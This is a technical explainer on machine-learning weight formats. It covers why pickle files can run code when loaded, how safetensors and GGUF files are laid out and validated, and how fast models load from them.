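# Safetensors, GGUF and the design of model weight formats that cannot run code

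## How loading a model file can run a program

Safetensors and GGUF are file formats for storing trained machine-learning models. Both hold a model's numbers and descriptions of those numbers, and neither has an instruction that lets a file call a function on the computer that opens it. This matters because the format machine learning used as it developed was pickle, the general storage format of the Python programming language, and a pickle file can run a program while it loads.

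### From tensors to files

A neural network computes with tensors, which are multi-dimensional arrays of numbers. Each tensor has a shape and a data type. For example, a tensor might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns of 16-bit floating-point numbers. Training adjusts some of these tensors, which are called the model's weights. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, sometimes with other training state needed to resume an interrupted run.

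A running program keeps its tensors in memory in its own layout. To save or send them, it must write them out as a sequence of bytes that another program can turn back into tensors. Writing the bytes is called serialization, and turning them back into tensors is called deserialization, or loading. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) points out that without serialization, everyone who wanted to use a model would have to retrain or rebuild it each time. Hugging Face, the best-known hub (a site where people publish and download models), hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026), and anyone can upload one.

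*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides model file formats into data-based and code-based ones. A file in a data-based format can hold only the kinds of content that the format's specification defines, such as a tensor's name, shape and bytes. A code-based file holds instructions for rebuilding whatever its author saved. Pickle is code-based because its designers wanted it to save a wide range of Python objects.

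### A pickle file is a list of instructions

Python programmers pickle dictionaries, dates and instances of their own classes as well as arrays. A loader cannot know in advance how to rebuild each of these, so the pickle module writes the steps into the file. For a class or function, it writes only the name and the module where Python can find it, not the code. On loading, Python imports the module and looks up the name. According to the Python documentation's *pickle* page, this lets a developer fix a bug in a class and still load objects saved under the old version. It also means that a pickle file must be able to specify what Python imports.

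The loader carries out the steps on what Python's developers call a pickle machine. A comment in their source code, reproduced by hacktivis.me, describes the machine as very simple. It executes each instruction once, in order, until it reaches one that means stop. It has no loops or conditions, and it keeps half-built objects on a stack, a pile that instructions take items from and add results to. This simplicity doesn't prevent attacks, because one of the instructions takes a function and some arguments from the stack and calls the function, which can supply any loops and conditions an attacker wants.

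Ordinary software routinely uses pickle's instruction to call a function. A class may define a method named `__reduce__`, which returns a function and the arguments that will recreate the object. The pickle module writes both into the file, and the loader later calls the function with those arguments. But the format doesn't require the function to be one that rebuilds an object. *PickleBall* (2025), a study of how to load pickled models more securely, explains that a file can name any function or class that Python can import.

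The Python documentation has a harmless example, 35 bytes long. Loading it goes like this:

1. Python imports the function `system` from its `os` module. This function hands a line of text to the operating system as a command.
2. The pickle machine puts the text "echo hello world" on the stack and wraps it up as the function's argument.
3. The machine calls the function. The operating system runs the command, and the words "hello world" appear on the screen.
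4. The machine reaches the stop instruction and returns what lies on top of the stack, which is the number 0, the command's report that it succeeded.

A program that expected a model gets a 0 instead and can report an error, but the command has already run. Checking the result of a load is therefore no defence, and an attack need not produce a suspicious result. Casey and colleagues print the instructions of two pickled models side by side. The benign one names the network's class, creates an instance and fills in its attributes. The malicious one first calls a Python function that executes text as code, here a command to delete the user's files, and then continues with the instructions for the original network. If an attacker used a command with less obvious effects, the victim would load the model and notice nothing.

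Besides calling functions, a pickle file can do harm by altering objects. Qin and colleagues identify three kinds of sensitive instruction: those that import something, those that invoke it, and those that alter an object. Alteration is a normal part of loading, since rebuilding a list means adding items to it, but a file can also alter objects that existed in the Python process before it was loaded. For example, Python keeps a registry that maps short numbers to functions so that files can import by number. A file can rewrite that registry and then use a number to call a function whose name never appears as an import. Qin and colleagues built such files and tested them on three scanners, programs that look for malicious pickles. PickleScan caught them all, ModelScan missed them all, and Fickling could not scan any.

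Public warnings about this risk date to 2011, according to *PickleBall*, and Python's pickle documentation opens with a warning to unpickle only trusted data. Machine learning adopted pickle anyway, largely through PyTorch, a widely used library whose ordinary save function writes pickle. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), the risk was acceptable while the field was young, but not once open model sharing became central to it. Pickle is still in use. Qin and colleagues found pickle-based models in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026.

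A file's name doesn't reliably show whether it contains a pickle, because libraries wrap pickles in ZIP and TAR archives and give them many different extensions. Of the 10,125 files that Qin and colleagues suspected of using pickle because of their extensions, 580 loaded without it. A program can also restrict which names a pickle may import. This makes pickle less dangerous, but it rejects some harmless models and doesn't make pickle a data-based format.

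### Two formats without instructions

Safetensors came first, and the release history of the Python package by Patry, Georges and De Kok begins with version 0.0.1 on 22 September 2022. Hugging Face made the format for sharing weights, with the express aim that loading a file should not be able to run code. A file therefore contains a short description of the tensors in JSON, a plain text format for structured data, followed by the raw numbers. Casey and colleagues note that this design leaves no place for the model's architecture, meaning the plan of which calculations to perform with which tensors, so a developer who wants to distribute the architecture must put it somewhere else.

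The llama.cpp project, which makes software for running language models on ordinary computers, introduced GGUF in August 2023, according to PRONOM's *GGML Universal File (GGUF)* (2026), an entry in the UK National Archives' register of file formats. GGUF replaced three earlier formats whose files did not identify the model's architecture. The specification, in the copy that Debian distributes, calls for a single file that contains everything needed to load the model, loads fast, can be read with a small amount of code in any programming language, and tolerates later additions. It does not list security among these goals. GGUF's designers passed over existing formats because of extra software dependencies, weak support for 4-bit quantization (storing weights at lower precision to save space) and the lack of a place for the model's vocabulary.

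GGUF's inability to call functions looks more like a by-product than a goal. A C program that loads tensors has no Python interpreter, so it has no use for instructions that need one. The property is real either way, but GGUF software may not have been written with hostile files in mind from the start.

Safetensors and GGUF are both designed for speed, particularly through memory mapping, which lets a program address a file's bytes as if they were already in memory. The operating system reads those bytes from disk only when the program uses them. A pickle loader has to carry out the file's instructions before the model can be used, whereas the loader of a mapped file can locate a tensor and use it in place.

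### What a model repository holds

A person who "downloads a model" usually gets a folder, the model repository. One commit on Hugging Face shows the contents of such a folder for Kimi-VL, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that takes images as well as text. There are 22 files. Leaving aside a README, a picture and a settings file for the version-control system, they fall into these groups:

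| Files | What they hold | What a program does with them |
|---|---|---|
| Seven `.safetensors` files and an index | The weights, in seven pieces, and a list of which piece has which tensor | Reads or maps the numbers |
| `config.json` and two other configuration files | Settings, such as the architecture and the sizes of its parts | Chooses and sizes the code that will use the weights |
| `tiktoken.model`, `tokenizer_config.json` | The tokenizer, which cuts text into the numbered pieces a model works on | Looks up pieces and numbers |
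| `chat_template.jinja` | The chat template, a small program in the Jinja language that turns a conversation into the text the model reads | Runs the template |
| Five `.py` files | Python code for the network, its configuration, its tokenizer and its handling of images | Runs the code, if the user allows it |

Safetensors covers only the weights, which are by far the largest part of the download but are useless without the other files. Hugging Face's *Loading models* documentation page describes the usual method, in which a single call in the company's transformers library downloads the weights and configuration together, and takes the weights from safetensors files where it finds them. The library has its own network code for common architectures, so it needs only the settings for those. Somebody has to supply the code for a new or unusual architecture, and the model's authors often put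 it in the repository. Transformers will not run this remote code unless the user sets the `trust_remote_code` option, and Hugging Face's documentation advises doing so only for repositories whose code the user has read.

A GGUF download can be a single file. Its metadata (descriptive fields stored with the tensors) includes the name of the architecture, the tokenizer and the chat template, which is stored as text. The program that loads the file supplies the code for that architecture.

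### Three claims in the word "safe"

People who call safetensors or GGUF a safe format may mean that the specification gives a file no way to call code, that the parser, which reads the file and interprets its fields, has no bug an attacker can exploit, or that no other software will later run anything in the file as a program. These claims are independent and need different evidence. At least one of them matters whenever someone chooses a format, tests a parser, converts an old checkpoint or inspects a download.

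The claim about the specification is the strongest of the three, and one can check it by reading the specification. A format is non-executable if this claim holds for it. GGUF's metadata, for example, may contain numbers, true-or-false values, text, and arrays of these. None of these values can tell a loader to import a module or call a function, and a loader that finds an unknown value can only stop or ignore it. However, the GGUF specification mentions a possible future extension that would store a computation graph in the file, so that a program could run a model whose architecture it does not already support. Such a graph would describe arithmetic on tensors, which is far more limited than calling any Python function, but it would still be a kind of instruction.

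Even if a format's specification has no flaws, a badly written parser can still be exploited. The parser has to rely, at least provisionally, on numbers in the file, such as the length of a name, the number of tensors and the size of each one. Suppose a file declares a tensor with 2³² rows and 2³² columns. It would have 2⁶⁴ entries, which is one more than the largest value an unsigned 64-bit variable can hold, so the calculated number of entries wraps round to 0. This kind of error, in which a result is too large for its variable, is called an integer overflow. If the parser then sets aside memory for 0 entries but handles the tensor as though it had its declared size, it reads or writes memory outside the area set aside, which is called an out-of-bounds access. Often the program just crashes, but in bad cases the attacker can read the neighbouring memory, or overwrite it and take control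 of the program, and so run code even though the format provides no way to do so.

The risk depends much more on the program reading the file than on the format. The safetensors library is written in Rust, which is designed to prevent most invalid memory accesses, while llama.cpp and related programs are written in C and C++, which leave the checking to the programmer. Outside auditors examined the safetensors library in 2023 and found no critical flaw that led to code execution. This is good evidence that the library was safe at the time, but EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* acknowledges that nobody can prove the absence of flaws. The audit also provides no evidence about the safety of other programs that read safetensors files.

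People most easily forget the claim about later interpretation, because it can fail even when the file format is sound. For example, the parser treats the chat template in a GGUF file as text of a given length and copies it into memory unchanged, but a template engine then runs it. The harm a hostile template can do depends on the engine and on how far its developers have restricted what templates can do, and the GGUF specification does not control either. The Python documentation's comparison of pickle with JSON includes the same caveat, that loading untrusted JSON does not "in itself" allow arbitrary code to run.

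For safetensors, the later programs are mostly outside the file, in the rest of the repository, and they can change while the weights stay in the same format. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came without a Jinja template, according to Hugging Face's *Add chat_template.jinja, byte-exact with apply_chat_template (transformers + llama.cpp)*, a proposal to add one. The rules for laying out a conversation were in a Python file in the repository, so a user who wanted the model's own formatting had to run or rewrite Moonshot's code.

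## Reading and validating a safetensors file

A safetensors file consists of a number giving the length of the header, the header itself, and the raw bytes of the tensors, in that order. The header contains everything a program needs to find a tensor, so the program can check the file's whole structure before it uses any weights. Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, the documentation of the Rust library, contains the specification. The Safetensors library's source code shows which rules the official reader enforces, and these differ from the specification in some places.

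### The layout

The first eight bytes hold N, the length of the header in bytes, as an unsigned 64-bit little-endian integer (least significant byte first). The next N bytes are the header, a JSON object in UTF-8 text. The remaining bytes are tensor data, called the byte buffer in the specification.

The header has one entry for each tensor, consisting of the tensor's name and three fields:

- `dtype` is the data type of the elements, such as `F32` for 32-bit floating-point numbers.
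- `shape` lists the dimensions, so `[2,3]` means two rows and three columns. An empty list means a single number. A dimension may be 0, in which case the tensor has no data.
- `data_offsets` holds two positions, BEGIN and END, counted from the start of the byte buffer and not from the start of the file. END is the position just after the tensor's last byte.

A tensor's dtype and shape determine its size in bytes, so a loader can check them against its offsets. If the tensor has dimensions d₁ to dₖ and each element takes b bits, then END − BEGIN must equal d₁ × … × dₖ × b / 8. The elements are in row-major order, with no gaps between them.

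The name `__metadata__` is reserved for free text, stored as a map from strings to strings. In the file for GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, the map contains only `"format": "pt"`, where `pt` stands for PyTorch. The library returns these strings to the calling program without interpreting them.

### A file of 152 bytes

Suppose a file holds two tensors. Tensor `a` is F32 with shape [2,3], so it needs 6 × 4 = 24 bytes, and tensor `b` is F16 with shape [4], so it needs 4 × 2 = 8. Without spaces, the header is:

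```
{"a":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,3],"data_offsets":[0,24]},"b":{"dtype":"F16","shape":[4],"data_offsets":[24,32]}}
```

This is 112 characters, each of which takes one byte. The file therefore has 8 + 112 + 32 = 152 bytes. If `a` holds the numbers 0 to 5 and `b` holds 1 to 4, its contents are as follows, with bytes in hexadecimal:

| Position in the file | Bytes | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | `70 00 00 00 00 00 00 00` | N = 112 |
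| 8–119 | `7B 22 61 22` … `7D 7D` | The JSON header, from `{"a"` to `}}` |
| 120–131 | `00 00 00 00 00 00 80 3F 00 00 00 40` | First row of `a`: 0, 1, 2 |
| 132–143 | `00 00 40 40 00 00 80 40 00 00 A0 40` | Second row of `a`: 3, 4, 5 |
| 144–151 | `00 3C 00 40 00 42 00 44` | `b`: 1, 2, 3, 4 |

To find `b`, a program adds 8 and N to `b`'s BEGIN offset, which gives 8 + 112 + 24 = 144. The official writer would produce exactly this file. It puts larger data types first, sorts by name within a type, and pads the header with spaces until its length is a multiple of 8. The header length here, 112, is already a multiple of 8, so the writer adds no spaces.

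### What the reader rejects

The official reader first checks that the header length N is at most 100,000,000 bytes and that the header fits inside the file. It then parses the JSON and sorts the tensors by their offsets. The first tensor must begin at 0, and each of the others must begin exactly where the previous one ended. The reader also checks that each tensor's size, calculated from its shape and data type, matches its offsets. The multiplication in this calculation reports an overflow instead of wrapping around. Finally, the last tensor must end where the file ends.

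Each of the following changes to the 152-byte file breaks one of these rules:

| Change | Why the reader rejects it | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Gap: give `b` the offsets [28,36] and insert four bytes before its data | `b` must begin at 24, where `a` ends | `InvalidOffset` |
| Overlap: give `b` the offsets [20,28] and remove the last four bytes | `b` must begin at 24 | `InvalidOffset` |
| Wrong size: give `a` the shape [2,2] | The shape needs 16 bytes and the offsets span 24 | `TensorInvalidInfo` |
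| Add one byte at the end | The tensors end at byte 152 and the file has 153 | `MetadataIncompleteBuffer` |
| Oversized header: set N to 100,000,001 | N exceeds the limit | `HeaderTooLarge` |
| Set N to 145 | The header would end at byte 153, past the end of the file | `InvalidHeaderLength` |
| Give `a` 2³² rows and 2³² columns, and adjust N | The number of elements does not fit in 64 bits | `ValidationOverflow` |

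The same comparison detects both gaps and overlaps, so there is less code to get wrong. The checks on total size and overflow correspond to the first two findings of Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), the audit that led to stricter rules.

The specification requires the header to begin with `{`, but the reader doesn't enforce this. The line of code that would do so is commented out, with a note to add it in version 0.4.0. According to the release notes for version 0.8.0, reproduced in GitHub's *Bump safetensors from 0.7.0 to 0.8.0* (2026), the leniency is now deliberate, and the reader accepts leading whitespace so that future writers can align the data to memory pages.

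The specification also forbids duplicate names but notes that some parsers may not respect this. The official reader has no error for a duplicate and keeps one entry per name, which is a problem if another program keeps a different one. Suppose a header lists two tensors of equal size and then lists them again with their offsets exchanged. A parser that keeps the first entries and one that keeps the last will both accept the file, but the second will load each tensor's data under the other's name. New readers should reject duplicates.

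Passing every check means that the file's structure is sound, but the weights may still be faulty because the reader does not check their values. These may include infinities and NaN (not a number).

### Why JSON, a size limit and no gaps

Hugging Face's documentation calls the choice of JSON "pretty arbitrary". People can read it, and its size and parsing time are tiny compared with the tensor data. But JSON allows several ways to write a number or a character, and the specification leaves the exact subset to whatever serde_json, the Rust library's JSON parser, accepts. This is the vaguest part of the specification for someone writing a reader in another language, and Hugging Face reserves the right to change how obscure cases are treated for safety reasons.

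The 100 MB limit on the header keeps a file from forcing the reader to parse an enormous JSON text. The entry for one small GPT-2 tensor takes 85 characters without spaces, so the limit leaves room for over a million such entries. The documentation lists the limit as a current property of the library, not as a rule of the format, and other programs have set their own limits. *anamnesis 0.4.6*, an independent reader, caps the header at 100 MiB (104,857,600 bytes), and according to a comment in its source code, the specification enforces no maximum. A header slightly over 100,000,000 bytes would therefore pass the size check in *anamnesis* but fail the one in the official library.

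The ban on overlapping tensors ensures that the loaded tensors can't take more memory than the size of the file. One of the library's tests builds a header in which ten tensors all occupy the same 16 bytes. A program that loaded them separately would need 160 bytes. With many more and larger tensors, a modest file could exhaust a computer's memory.

Contrary to the documentation, the ban on gaps does not prevent polyglot files, which are valid in two or more formats at once. It stops someone from appending a second file after the tensors or hiding one between them, but a writer can still declare a tensor of plain bytes that the model never uses and put anything in it. This could be a ZIP archive at the end of the file, where ZIP programs look for the archive's directory. The rule guarantees that every byte after the header belongs to a named tensor, so an inspector has a complete list of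 where to look.

### Models in several files

Large models are usually split into several files, called shards. *Speeding up Model Loading with fastsafetensors* (Yoshimura, Chiba and colleagues, 2025) describes tests with Bloom, a model with 176 billion parameters, which took up 328 GB in 72 files. Each shard is a complete safetensors file, with its own header and with offsets measured from the start of its own byte buffer. A separate JSON file, usually called `model.safetensors.index.json`, contains a `weight_map` that lists which shard holds each tensor. To load a tensor, a program looks up its name in the index, opens that shard and reads its header.

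The reader validates each shard separately, without reading the index. A thorough check of a download should also confirm that each tensor in the index is in the shard listed for it, and that the shards contain no tensors missing from the index.

### Zero-copy and lazy loading

Zero-copy loading means using the bytes where they already are instead of copying them. A safetensors file stores numbers in the form that programs use for computation, so a program running on the CPU can map the file and create tensors that point into the mapping. If the file's contents are already in the page cache, where the operating system keeps recently read files in memory, nothing needs copying except the header, which the program has to parse.

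Lazy loading means reading only the tensors one wants, or parts of them. Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* shows how to inspect a model on the hub without downloading it. One web request fetches the first eight bytes, which give the header's length, and a second fetches the header. GPT-2's header lists a tensor of 768 F32 numbers between offsets 223,154,176 and 223,157,248, a span of 3,072 bytes, or four for each number.

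The feature is most valuable when several processors share a model. In *DeepServe* (2025), a system for serving language models, each process reads only its own part of the weights from the safetensors files. Hugging Face reports that this kind of loading cut the time to load Bloom onto eight GPUs from ten minutes with ordinary PyTorch files to 45 seconds. How well it works depends on whether a matrix is split by rows or by columns. In the 152-byte example, the first row of `a` is one run of 12 bytes, while its first column is two separate pieces of 4 bytes. Splitting a real matrix by columns produces thousands of small pieces.

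Most GPUs have their own memory, so the weights must still be copied there. A GPU can read ordinary memory over PCIe, the connection between it and the rest of the computer, but a language model reads its active weights again for every token (piece of text) it generates. Copying the weights once at the start is therefore better. *The Ingestion Tax* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that reading mapped files over PCIe was 39 times slower on an Nvidia RTX 5070 Ti.

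On machines whose CPU and GPU share memory, the GPU can use weights without copying them, although Hugging Face's documentation concludes that a GPU always needs a copy. On an Apple M5 Max, Si and colleagues had the GPU read the file's pages in place and reached 516 GB/s, compared with 53 to 82 GB/s when standard framework functions copied the weights before use. The gain is large only when a second full set of weights does not fit in memory, so the program would otherwise have to copy repeatedly. With Qwen2.5-72B, reading in place gave 7.14 tokens per second, while repeated copying gave 0.94. Copying once and keeping the result gave 7.23, so in that case reading in place saves only memory and startup time.

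### How fast loading is in practice

*ServerlessLLM* (2024) found that safetensors files loaded about twice as fast as PyTorch's own pickle-based files, mainly because PyTorch copied the data into ordinary memory before copying it into the GPU's. In the same tests, a loader with its own file layout was 3.6 to 4.7 times faster than safetensors, and later work explains much of that difference.

Yoshimura and colleagues tested the standard safetensors library on four solid-state drives that could together deliver 28 GB/s, but it never read faster than 5 GB/s. The library creates the tensors one by one in ordinary memory, copies each to the GPU, and relies on the operating system to predict which part of the mapped file to fetch next. Their loader, fastsafetensors, first moves large blocks of the file into GPU memory and creates the tensors there. It was 4.8 to 7.5 times faster and reached 26.4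 GB/s. It reads ordinary safetensors files, so the format can't have caused the standard library's slowness. According to *fastsafetensors 0.5.0*, the loader is now an option in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving models.

The overhead of handling tensors one at a time grows with their number, and recent models have many. *FlashBoot* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and tens of thousands of tensors, on a rack of Nvidia GB300 GPUs. Each GPU's share was 217 GB, which the hardware could move in about 1.2 seconds. The safetensors library and a research loader took 45 to 67 seconds, even with the files already in memory, partly because small transfers are slow. On the link between GPUs, a 1 MB transfer ran at 47 GB/s, and only transfers above about 2 GB reached the full 826 GB/s.

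To reduce this delay, Zhu and colleagues keep all weights in one continuous block and move it all at once. This cut the loading time for a smaller DeepSeek model from 20.1 seconds to 0.4. The comparison somewhat favors their system, because it had divided, quantized and rearranged the weights beforehand, while the other loaders did this during the measured time. The result still suggests that little of the delay comes from the amount of data.

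How much faster loading helps depends on how much of the startup time loading takes. Yoshimura and colleagues found that it took 92% on average. *Breaking the Ice* (Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang, 2026) reports only 7 to 10% in vLLM. The two studies tested very different setups. Yoshimura and colleagues read models of up to 328 GB from drives, in an older server program. Kabakibo and colleagues used models of at most 32 billion parameters, mostly already in memory, and a version of vLLM that spends much of its startup preparing optimized code for the GPU. In the vLLM tests, CoreWeave's Tensorizer, which has its own file format, loaded models in 53 to 60% of the time safetensors took. At a 7 to 10% share, that shortens the whole startup by less than 5%, which is a poor reason to give up a widely supported format. Someone who often starts very large models on many GPUs has more to gain, but can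 usually get the speedup by changing the loader rather than the format.

### Criticisms of the design

*Transposing tensor files* (mmapped.blog, 2024) makes the most systematic criticism of the format's layout and gives three reasons for moving the header to the end of the file. With the header first, a writer needs two passes, one to collect the tensor descriptions and one to write the data. Offsets have to be relative to the start of the byte buffer, because a tensor's absolute position depends on the header's length, which depends on how many digits the offsets have. Adding a tensor also means rewriting the whole file. With the header last, a writer could write each tensor as it arrived, record its absolute position, and add more tensors later by overwriting the old header. The post finds no disadvantage in this layout.

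Because the header comes first, a program that receives a safetensors file over a network can check the structure and put each tensor in its place as the data arrives. If the header came last, the program would have to wait for the end of the file or request the header separately. Putting the header first does make files harder to write and edit, but usually not by much. The official writer's first pass needs only types, shapes and sizes, so it takes almost no work when the model is already in memory. It is a burden for a program that produces tensors one at a time and doesn't know their shapes in advance. People seldom add tensors to a published model, and because the specification allows spaces after the JSON, a program can replace a header in place with another that is no longer than the original.

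The post's other suggestion is harder to answer. A safetensors file has no fixed signature at the start and no version number. If a file uses a new data type, an old reader stops at the unknown name instead of misreading the data. But if the maintainers changed the meaning of an existing field, an old reader could not detect the change.

Yoshimura and colleagues object that the format doesn't define alignment, meaning the multiples at which data must start in memory. GPU code can fail if a number starts at an odd address, and some published Llama and Bloom files have headers of odd length. Their loader therefore copies such tensors again within the GPU, although they measured no significant delay. The current safetensors writer largely solves the problem for new files by padding the header and putting the larger types first, so that every tensor starts at a multiple of its element size. The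 format doesn't require this, so a reader must still handle files with misaligned tensors.

Casey and colleagues raise the broader objection that the limits on what a file can hold may deter some developers from using the format, though these limits also make it non-executable.

### Data types and plans

The library's source code lists 20 data types: Booleans, signed and unsigned integers of 8, 16, 32 and 64 bits, floating-point numbers of 16, 32 and 64 bits, bfloat16 (a 16-bit type with the range of a 32-bit float), complex numbers, and six floating-point types of 8 bits or fewer for quantized models. Version 0.8.0, released in June 2026, added two more 8-bit types for AMD hardware. A single 4-bit or 6-bit value does not fill a whole number of bytes, so the reader checks that the whole tensor does. For example, it accepts a tensor of two 4-bit numbers (one byte) but rejects a tensor of three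 with the error `MisalignedSlice`. It also returns an error if a program requests part of a tensor that starts or ends in the middle of a byte.

Hugging Face published a roadmap for safetensors in April 2026, when the project joined the PyTorch Foundation. It includes loading tensors onto CUDA (Nvidia), ROCm (AMD) and other accelerators without first placing them in ordinary memory. The maintainers also plan interfaces for models split across several GPUs, either by slicing every layer or by grouping whole layers, so that each process loads only what it needs. Programmers can already do this by hand with lazy loading. The maintainers intend to formalize support for 8-bit floating-point numbers, integers smaller than a byte, and the GPTQ and AWQ methods of quantization, which compress weights in blocks. They are also working with the PyTorch team so that PyTorch itself can use safetensors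 to save models.

Version 0.8.0 delivered part of the first item by loading tensors directly into GPU buffers on Apple computers. It also lets users replace memory mapping with pread, an operating-system call that copies a chosen stretch of a file into memory. The PyTorch Foundation's mid-2026 update, *Driving the Future of Open Source AI*, describes a next step for Nvidia GPUs in which several threads will use pread to fill memory that the GPU can copy from directly. The project is also exploring GPUDirect Storage, which sends data from drive to GPU without passing through ordinary memory. Yoshimura and colleagues' results suggest that the pread work should come first, since their loader reached 25.8 GB/s without GPUDirect Storage and 26.4 GB/s with it. The maintainers have not yet settled whether the library can stop relying on PyTorch and other frameworks to manage the memory, because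 some frameworks may not support the necessary way of handing tensors over.

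## Reading and validating a GGUF file

GGUF keeps a model's settings, vocabulary and weights in one file, so a program has much more to parse than in a safetensors file. Most of the layout is a response to problems with earlier formats.

### The problem with unnamed settings

GGUF comes from the developers around GGML, the C library that does the arithmetic in llama.cpp. Their three earlier formats, GGML, GGMF and GGJT, all began with a signature and a list of hyperparameters, which are settings such as the number of layers. The list held numbers without names or types, so a program needed code specifying what each position meant for a given architecture. According to the GGUF specification, in Debian's *gguf.md*, developers could add a new setting only at the end of the list. The vocabulary came next in the file, so an older program would read the new number as the start of the vocabulary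 and could not reliably detect the error.

Developers avoided breaking compatibility by putting new information in existing fields. In GGML files, they multiplied the version of the quantization format by 1,000 and added it to the number that identified the main data type of the weights. Some programs did not separate the two values when reading the field.

The GitHub proposal that led to GGUF, *ggml : unified file format*, kept most of GGJT but stored the settings as name-value pairs that a program can read in any order. Developers can therefore add a setting under a new name, and older programs can ignore it. The proposal also required everything to stay in a single file.

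Several people in the discussion wanted to extend safetensors instead. The proposal's author replied that JSON was awkward for a C project with no dependencies, and that GGML's quantization formats had recently changed incompatibly twice in two weeks. Safetensors files containing weights in those formats would not have worked in other safetensors programs. The author hoped to retire the new format within a few months and move everyone to safetensors, but llama.cpp still uses GGUF.

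An early draft of the *GGUF* specification included the length in bytes of every metadata value and the number of elements in every tensor. The current version omits both because a reader can calculate them from other fields. This leaves fewer numbers that can contradict each other, but a reader can no longer skip a value of unknown type. It has to reject the file because it can't determine where the value ends. Version 2 widened most lengths and counts from 32 to 64 bits, and version 3, the current one, added support for big-endian computers, which store the most significant byte first.

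### The layout

A GGUF file starts with a header of 24 bytes:

| Position | Field | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Magic number, the bytes `47 47 55 46` ("GGUF") | 4 bytes |
| 4–7 | Version of the format, now 3 | 32-bit unsigned integer |
| 8–15 | Number of tensors | 64-bit unsigned integer |
| 16–23 | Number of metadata pairs | 64-bit unsigned integer |

The metadata pairs follow, then a description of each tensor, then padding, then the tensor data.

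A metadata pair consists of a key, a 32-bit number that gives the value's type, and the value. The key is a string, and every string in GGUF consists of a 64-bit length followed by that many bytes of text, with no terminator. There are 13 types of value: signed and unsigned integers of four sizes, floating-point numbers of two sizes, Booleans, strings and arrays. An array starts with the type and number of its elements. An array of the strings "a", "bc" and "d" therefore takes 4 + 8 + 9 + 10 + 9 = 40 bytes. Because the array gives its length in elements, not bytes, a reader can find the end of an array of strings only by going through them one by one.

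A tensor's description holds its name, the number of dimensions (at most 4), the dimensions, a number for the data type, and an offset from the start of the tensor data. GGUF lists the row length first, so a matrix with two rows and three columns has the dimensions 3 and 2, whereas its shape in safetensors is `[2,3]`.

Each tensor must start at a multiple of the file's alignment, which the key `general.alignment` sets. If the key is missing, the alignment is 32 bytes. The writer fills the space in between with zeros. To round a position x up to a multiple of the alignment A, a program calculates

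x + (A − x mod A) mod A.

GGUF is meant to keep a model in one file, but a model can also be split into several. In the original discussion, one user asked for this because Hugging Face did not accept files above 50 GB. The specification's naming convention now marks the parts with endings such as `00003-of-00009`.

### What the metadata describes

The program reads the key `general.architecture` to choose which of its built-in networks to use, for example `llama`. If any tensor is quantized, `general.quantization_version` must also be present. Keys for the network's settings start with the architecture's name. The specification requires seven of these for `llama`, including `llama.block_count` (the number of layers) and `llama.attention.head_count`.

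The tokenizer takes up most of the metadata in a typical language model. `tokenizer.ggml.model` names the kind of tokenizer, and `tokenizer.ggml.tokens` is an array of strings in which each token's position is its ID. Other arrays may give each token a score and a type, and separate keys identify special tokens such as the one that ends a text. The metadata can also include Hugging Face's entire `tokenizer.json` as a single string.

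The chat template is a string too, under `tokenizer.chat_template`.

### A file of 288 bytes

Suppose a file holds two tensors. Tensor `a` has 96 weights in three rows of 32, stored in the quantized type Q4_0. Tensor `b` has four 32-bit floating-point numbers.

Q4_0 stores weights in blocks of 32. Each block has a 16-bit scale and 32 numbers of 4 bits, which makes 2 + 16 = 18 bytes, or 4.5 bits per weight. Tensor `a` has 96 / 32 = 3 blocks, so it takes 54 bytes. With the default alignment of 32, the next tensor starts at 54 + (32 − 22) mod 32 = 64.

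The whole file looks like this:

| Position in the file | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0–23 | Header: version 3, two tensors, two metadata pairs |
| 24–68 | `general.architecture` = "llama" (28 bytes for the key, 4 for the type, 13 for the value) |
| 69–112 | `general.quantization_version` = 2 (36 + 4 + 4 bytes) |
| 113–153 | Description of `a`: dimensions 32 and 3, type Q4_0, offset 0 |
| 154–186 | Description of `b`: dimension 4, type F32, offset 64 |
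| 187–191 | 5 bytes of padding |
| 192–245 | Data of `a` |
| 246–255 | 10 bytes of padding |
| 256–271 | Data of `b` |
| 272–287 | 16 bytes of padding |

The last byte of the descriptions is at position 186, so the tensor data starts at the next multiple of 32, which is 192. Tensor `b` is at 192 + 64 = 256. The structure is valid, but no program could run the model, because the seven settings for `llama` are missing.

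### What a reader must check

Almost every number in the file determines how much memory a reader sets aside or where it reads next, so the reader has to check each one before using it. The table compares the necessary checks with those in llama.cpp's reader, based on an April 2026 copy on Hugging Face.

| Field | What to check | llama.cpp's reader, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Magic number and version | Both are ones the program supports | Accepts versions 2 and 3 |
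| Numbers of tensors and metadata pairs | The rest of the file could hold that many, and they are below a sensible limit | Rejects only negative counts and ones too large for memory addresses |
| String length | No more than the bytes left in the file, and below a limit | Checks both, with a limit of 1 GiB |
| Type of value | One of the 13 types | Rejects unknown types and arrays of arrays |
| Array length | Elements × minimum size is no more than the bytes left | Checks this and allows at most 2³⁰ elements |
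| Keys and tensor names | No duplicates, and within the length limits | Rejects duplicates and long tensor names, but allows keys of up to 1 GiB |
| Alignment | A 32-bit integer, a power of two and at least 8, with an upper limit | Requires a power of two, with no upper limit |
| Number of dimensions | At most 4 | Checks this |
| Dimensions | Not negative, zeros handled, and the product fits in 64 bits | Rejects negative values and overflow, but not zeros |
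| Tensor type | A known type, with rows that are whole blocks | Checks both |
| Size in bytes | The calculation does not overflow | Checks this |
| Offset | Equals the total padded size of the tensors before it | Checks this |
| End of the data | The file contains every tensor and nothing more | Checks for missing data only when it loads the tensors itself |

Each row of a quantized tensor must fill a whole number of blocks. Q4_0 uses blocks of 32 weights, so the reader rejects a Q4_0 tensor with two rows of 48 weights, even though the total of 96 is a multiple of 32.

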